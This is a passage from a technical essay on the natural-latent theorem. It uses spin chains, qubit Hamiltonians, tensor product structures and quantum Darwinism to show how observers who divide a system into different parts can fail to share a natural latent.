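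This limitation matters most for successive theories. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept will survive in a later theory, as Newtonian concepts survive in general relativity. They apply this only where the old theory's predictions were correct. But Newton's predictions are nearly always slightly wrong by the standards of general relativity, and the theorem doesn't yet cover small disagreements.

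## When two descriptions divide the world into different parts

The natural-latent theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time. Their proof doesn't require this, and the parts needn't include everything Alice and Bob observe. Dual descriptions often share no such parts. In AdS/CFT, for example, a quantity at the centre of the interior corresponds to one spread over much of the boundary. A much simpler pair of descriptions shows what can then happen to a natural latent.

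### Spins and neighbour products

In an Ising model on a line of 20 spins instead of a grid, with K = 3, two neighbours point in different directions with probability 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.25%, and all 20 spins point the same way 95% of the time. (The figures for this chain are worked out here from the model's definition.) Alice takes spins 1–10 as X₁ and spins 11–20 as X₂. The halves affect each other only through spins 10 and 11, and they share 0.975 bits of information.

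The common direction of the spins is an approximate natural latent. Alice can define it precisely as the sign of the tenth spin. The two halves are independent given that sign, so the mediation error is zero. The first half contains the sign, and the second half leaves only 0.025 bits of uncertainty about it.

Bob describes the same chain by its first spin, s₁, and the 19 products of neighbours, bᵢ = sᵢsᵢ₊₁. A product is +1 if the neighbours agree and −1 if they don't. No information is lost, because

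sₖ = s₁b₁b₂…bₖ₋₁.

The energy is −J(b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₉). Each product has its own term, so all 20 of Bob's variables are independent. His first half consists of the first spin and the first nine products, and his second half consists of the other ten products.

| | Alice's spins | Bob's first spin and products |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first half | 1.22 bits | 1.22 bits |
| Entropy of the second half | 1.22 bits | 0.25 bits |
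| Information the halves share | 0.975 bits | 0 |
| Entropy of the whole chain | 1.47 bits | 1.47 bits |

Bob's first half contains the same information as Alice's. In the second half, he has replaced the direction of spin 11 with whether spins 10 and 11 agree. Only his first half therefore contains the chain's direction, and nothing in his second half helps to predict it.

Because Bob's halves are independent, his only exact natural latent is a constant, which contains no information. A latent with small errors can contain very little. A constant mediates perfectly between Bob's halves, so by the theorem's error bound, a latent with a redundancy error of ε has an entropy of at most 2ε.

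Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every arrangement of the chain, and each can compute all of the other's variables. But Alice's latent isn't natural for Bob, who needs no latent to explain how his halves are related. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they haven't agreed on X₁ and X₂.

### One quantum system, two pairs of qubits

Dawid and Franzmann give a quantum example with two qubits, which are systems with two basis states each, such as the spin of a silver atom. The operators σᶻ and σˣ stand for a qubit's spin along two perpendicular axes, with possible values +1 and −1. The Hamiltonian is

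H = Jσ₁ᶻσ₂ᶻ + h(σ₁ˣ + σ₂ˣ),

where J is the strength of the interaction between the qubits and h the strength of a magnetic field. Now define four new operators:

μ₁ᶻ = σ₁ˣ, μ₂ᶻ = σ₁ˣσ₂ˣ, μ₁ˣ = σ₁ᶻσ₂ᶻ, μ₂ˣ = σ₂ᶻ.

These obey all the rules for the spins of two qubits, but they aren't the same qubits as before. For instance, the second new qubit's spin along z is a joint property of both old ones. In terms of the new qubits,

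H = Jμ₁ˣ + hμ₁ᶻ + hμ₁ᶻμ₂ᶻ.

The energies are easy to find in this form, because μ₂ᶻ never changes. If μ₂ᶻ is −1, the last two terms cancel and the energies are ±J. If it is +1, the two terms sum to 2hμ₁ᶻ and the energies are ±√(J² + 4h²). (Dawid and Franzmann's preprint has h² where this calculation gives 4h².) With J = h = 1, the energies are ±1 and ±√5. The energies are the same in both divisions, because H is the same operator.

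The two descriptions differ in how their parts are related. Two subsystems are entangled if their joint state can't be split into a separate state for each, and the entropy of either subsystem alone measures how entangled they are. In the lowest-energy state, a direct calculation gives 0.30 bits of entanglement between the old qubits and none between the new ones. If Alice and a colleague each measure one old qubit along z, their results differ 72% of the time, so the results share 0.15 bits of information. If they each measure a new qubit instead, their results are independent whatever they measure.

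Physicists call such a division a tensor product structure. Dawid and Franzmann point out that without one, nobody can say whether this is a pair of interacting qubits or a single system with four energy levels.

### Does space supply the parts?

An obvious objection to the theory of natural latents is that its definitions depend on the choice of variables. Its defenders reply that the local structure of our universe strongly favours one way of dividing it into parts. For example, it would make no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space. People can still label the states within each patch as they like, but this doesn't change what information the patch contains.

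The point about relabelling is correct, but scientists do use variables that mix distant patches. They can describe a cluster of stars by its centre of mass and each star's position relative to it. In the original variables, which are the positions of the individual stars, any large group of stars shows roughly where the cluster is, so the cluster's location is an approximate natural latent. In the new variables, only the centre of mass gives the location. Physicists describe the hydrogen atom in the same way, because the motion of the whole atom and the electron's motion relative to the proton don't affect each other.

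The spin chain is a harder case for defenders of locality, because each of Bob's products involves only two neighbouring spins. But the inverse map is not local, since computing the last spin takes all 20 of Bob's variables. One could therefore require locality in both directions, for instance by letting each new variable depend only on old variables within three places of it, and vice versa.

That would protect Alice's latent. The new first half would still determine spins 1–7, and the new second half would still determine spins 14–20. The sign of spin 7 would then have a redundancy error of at most 0.13 bits and a mediation error of at most 0.15 bits.

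But Bob could make the same demand. If he starts from his products and allows only changes that are local in both directions, the halves will never share more than 0.15 bits, so Alice's latent will never appear. The requirement prevents moving between the two descriptions but doesn't determine which to start from.

### What the energy levels determine

Physicists could instead choose the division with the simplest interactions. For the chain, this would favour Bob, because the energy is a sum over pairs of neighbouring spins in Alice's description but over single variables in his. A magnetic field along the chain would favour Alice instead. It adds energy in proportion to s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₀, and Bob has to write the last term as a product of all 20 of his variables. A compass near the end of the chain also responds to the last spin, not to a product of neighbours. These interactions are a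 good reason to prefer Alice's description, but that reason depends on what exists besides the chain.

In quantum mechanics, a Hamiltonian written without reference to any parts amounts to a list of energy levels. Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, asked whether this list is enough to identify the parts. They required that only a few parts interact at a time. Most lists of energy levels allow no division that meets this requirement. For example, ten qubits have 1,024 energy levels, but a Hamiltonian with at most pairwise interactions between them has only 436 adjustable coefficients, too few to produce most lists of 1,024 levels.

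Cotler and colleagues argue that a suitable division, if one exists, is almost always unique. The Ising chain is an exception, because a map like the one for two qubits gives it two quite different local descriptions. The uniqueness proof assumes that at least one Hamiltonian has a unique local description. They found such a Hamiltonian numerically for a small chain of qubits, with the same interaction between each pair of neighbours and no other interactions. For larger systems they only conjecture that examples exist. All their results concern finitely many subsystems with finitely many states each.

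This criterion also differs from spatial locality. Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025) point out in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* that Newtonian gravity acts between pairs of bodies however far apart they are. A chain in which every spin also interacts with the one 1,000 places away would meet the criterion too. Soulas and colleagues add that most Hamiltonians have some division in which the interactions are approximately pairwise, so finding such a division is no sign that it is special.

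### One division or a class of divisions

Soulas and colleagues explain that the Hamiltonian selects at most a class of divisions in which it looks the same, although many readers took Cotler and colleagues to have shown that it selects a single division. *Why the Hamilton operator alone is not enough* (2009) had already proved that one Hamiltonian can be compatible with several tensor product structures, each with its own positions and momenta. Cristi Stoica argued in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021) that adding further conditions doesn't make the division unique.

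Soulas and colleagues reconstruct a simple proof that some changes preserve the Hamiltonian but not the division into qubits. Multiplying each energy state by its own phase leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged. For two qubits, this gives four phases that one can choose independently, but at most three independent adjustments of this kind can also preserve the division. For ten qubits, the numbers are 1,024 and 11.

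The passage of time is one such change. The first qubit's spin a minute from now corresponds to an operator on the system now, usually one that involves both qubits. The operators for the two qubits' spins a minute from now therefore define another way to divide the system, and the Hamiltonian has exactly the same form when written in these operators.

If Alice takes the present qubits as X₁ and X₂ and Bob takes the qubits of a minute from now, they will agree on the laws and the number of parts, but they won't have the same X₁. So even where the result of Cotler and colleagues applies, it doesn't provide the shared division that the natural-latent theorem assumes.

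Soulas and colleagues propose using the system's state as well as its Hamiltonian to fix the division. They prove that, for finite systems, the state and Hamiltonian together can determine exactly one tensor product structure if one specifies how the structure must relate to them, for example by specifying how entangled the state is between the parts.

Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replies that this construction can't describe change. Suppose two qubits start out unentangled and become entangled as they interact. The change from the first state to the second leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged, so a rule that uses only the Hamiltonian and the current state must select a new division, related to the second state exactly as the first division was to the first state. The parts in the new division are still unentangled, although experiments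 show that entanglement changes.

One could apply the rule at a single moment and keep the resulting division, but then someone has to choose the moment. One could also let the specified relation change over time in just the right way, but Stoica objects that this assumes the answer, like claiming to derive the electron's mass by fixing its value. I think this objection is strong against any attempt to recover the whole world from the Hamiltonian and the state alone. It is weaker against someone who already has a division for other reasons and wants to know how much the Hamiltonian supports it.

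X₁ and X₂ are often an earlier and a later observation, which raises the related question of where causal order comes from. When researchers find a system's parts from its energy levels, the Hamiltonian normally fixes causal order in advance. Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues (2026), in *Causality from the spectrum*, extend this approach to ask how that order could emerge.

### Redundant records in the environment

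Another proposal, quantum Darwinism, explains the appearance of a classical world by the copying of information into many parts of the environment. When light falls on a cup, for example, a vast number of photons carry away information about where it is. Different people catch different photons, so they can agree about the cup's position without disturbing it.

The connection with natural latents is close. Suppose an atom and two photons are in the state

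0.8|000⟩ + 0.6|111⟩,

where the first digit stands for the atom and the others for the photons. Each photon, if measured, is 0 with probability 64%, and the two photons always agree. The common value is therefore redundant, and it also mediates between the photons.

In *Branching States as The Emergent Structure of a Quantum Universe*, Touil, Anza and colleagues (2024) study states that branch in this way, with a separate record in each part of the environment. They prove that this is the only structure compatible with zero discord, a measure of how far correlations are quantum rather than classical. A state with small but nonzero discord is close to the branching form.

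In 2017 Jess Riedel showed that, given a division of space into regions, redundant records determine a unique way of splitting the wave function into branches, provided that no record is spread over too large a region. This gives some hope that different observers will find the same facts, but only once the regions have been chosen.

The three-particle state shows why they have to. Keep the atom as it is, but describe each photon by whether it matches the atom. The state is then

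(0.8|0⟩ + 0.6|1⟩)|match⟩|match⟩.

The photons still always agree, but only because each always matches the atom. Neither new part contains a record of whether the atom is 0 or 1. A one-to-one change of variables has removed the redundancy, as it did with Bob's neighbour products.

Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, note that the usual theory of how quantum systems come to look classical assumes a division into system and environment. They instead fix a Hamiltonian and search for divisions whose parts behave almost classically, allowing that there may be several. If there are, two observers could each see a classical world, with no part common to both worlds.

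### Observers with different instruments

People can usually agree on X₁ and X₂ because they have similar eyes and use similar instruments. *Abstractions are not Natural* uses this to criticise the claim that many kinds of mind will converge on the same concepts. If one system sees through a colour camera and another through a black-and-white one, only the first is likely to form a concept of blue. A commenter on the post replies that different senses make convergence harder but don't prevent it. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people were capable enough to detect them.

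The natural-latent theorem can apply to the two cameras, because it requires the systems to agree only on some observations. They can apply it to the brightness of two patches of the picture and ignore colour. But they still need to recognize the same two patches, and a system that received only sums and differences of distant pixels might not.

A broader objection is that physics is a patchwork of theories, each suited to a certain scale, and that what observers can measure depends on the scale of their instruments. On this view, agreement among today's AI systems is weak evidence that nature has one set of parts, because the systems learn from photographs and texts that people made at human scales. This is a reasonable warning about that evidence, but observers working at different scales can sometimes divide the world into the same parts. Someone who tracks every molecule of a gas and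 someone who measures only its density in each cubic centimetre can both take the left half of the container as X₁ and the right half as X₂. The first can also compute every density the second measures.

Crystals are more difficult because physicists often describe a crystal's heat in terms of vibrations that extend through the whole crystal, not the motions of single atoms. If Alice's parts are groups of atoms and Bob's are groups of vibrations, none of her parts corresponds to any of his. They can translate their complete descriptions into each other, but they can't use the natural-latent theorem until one of them adopts the other's parts.
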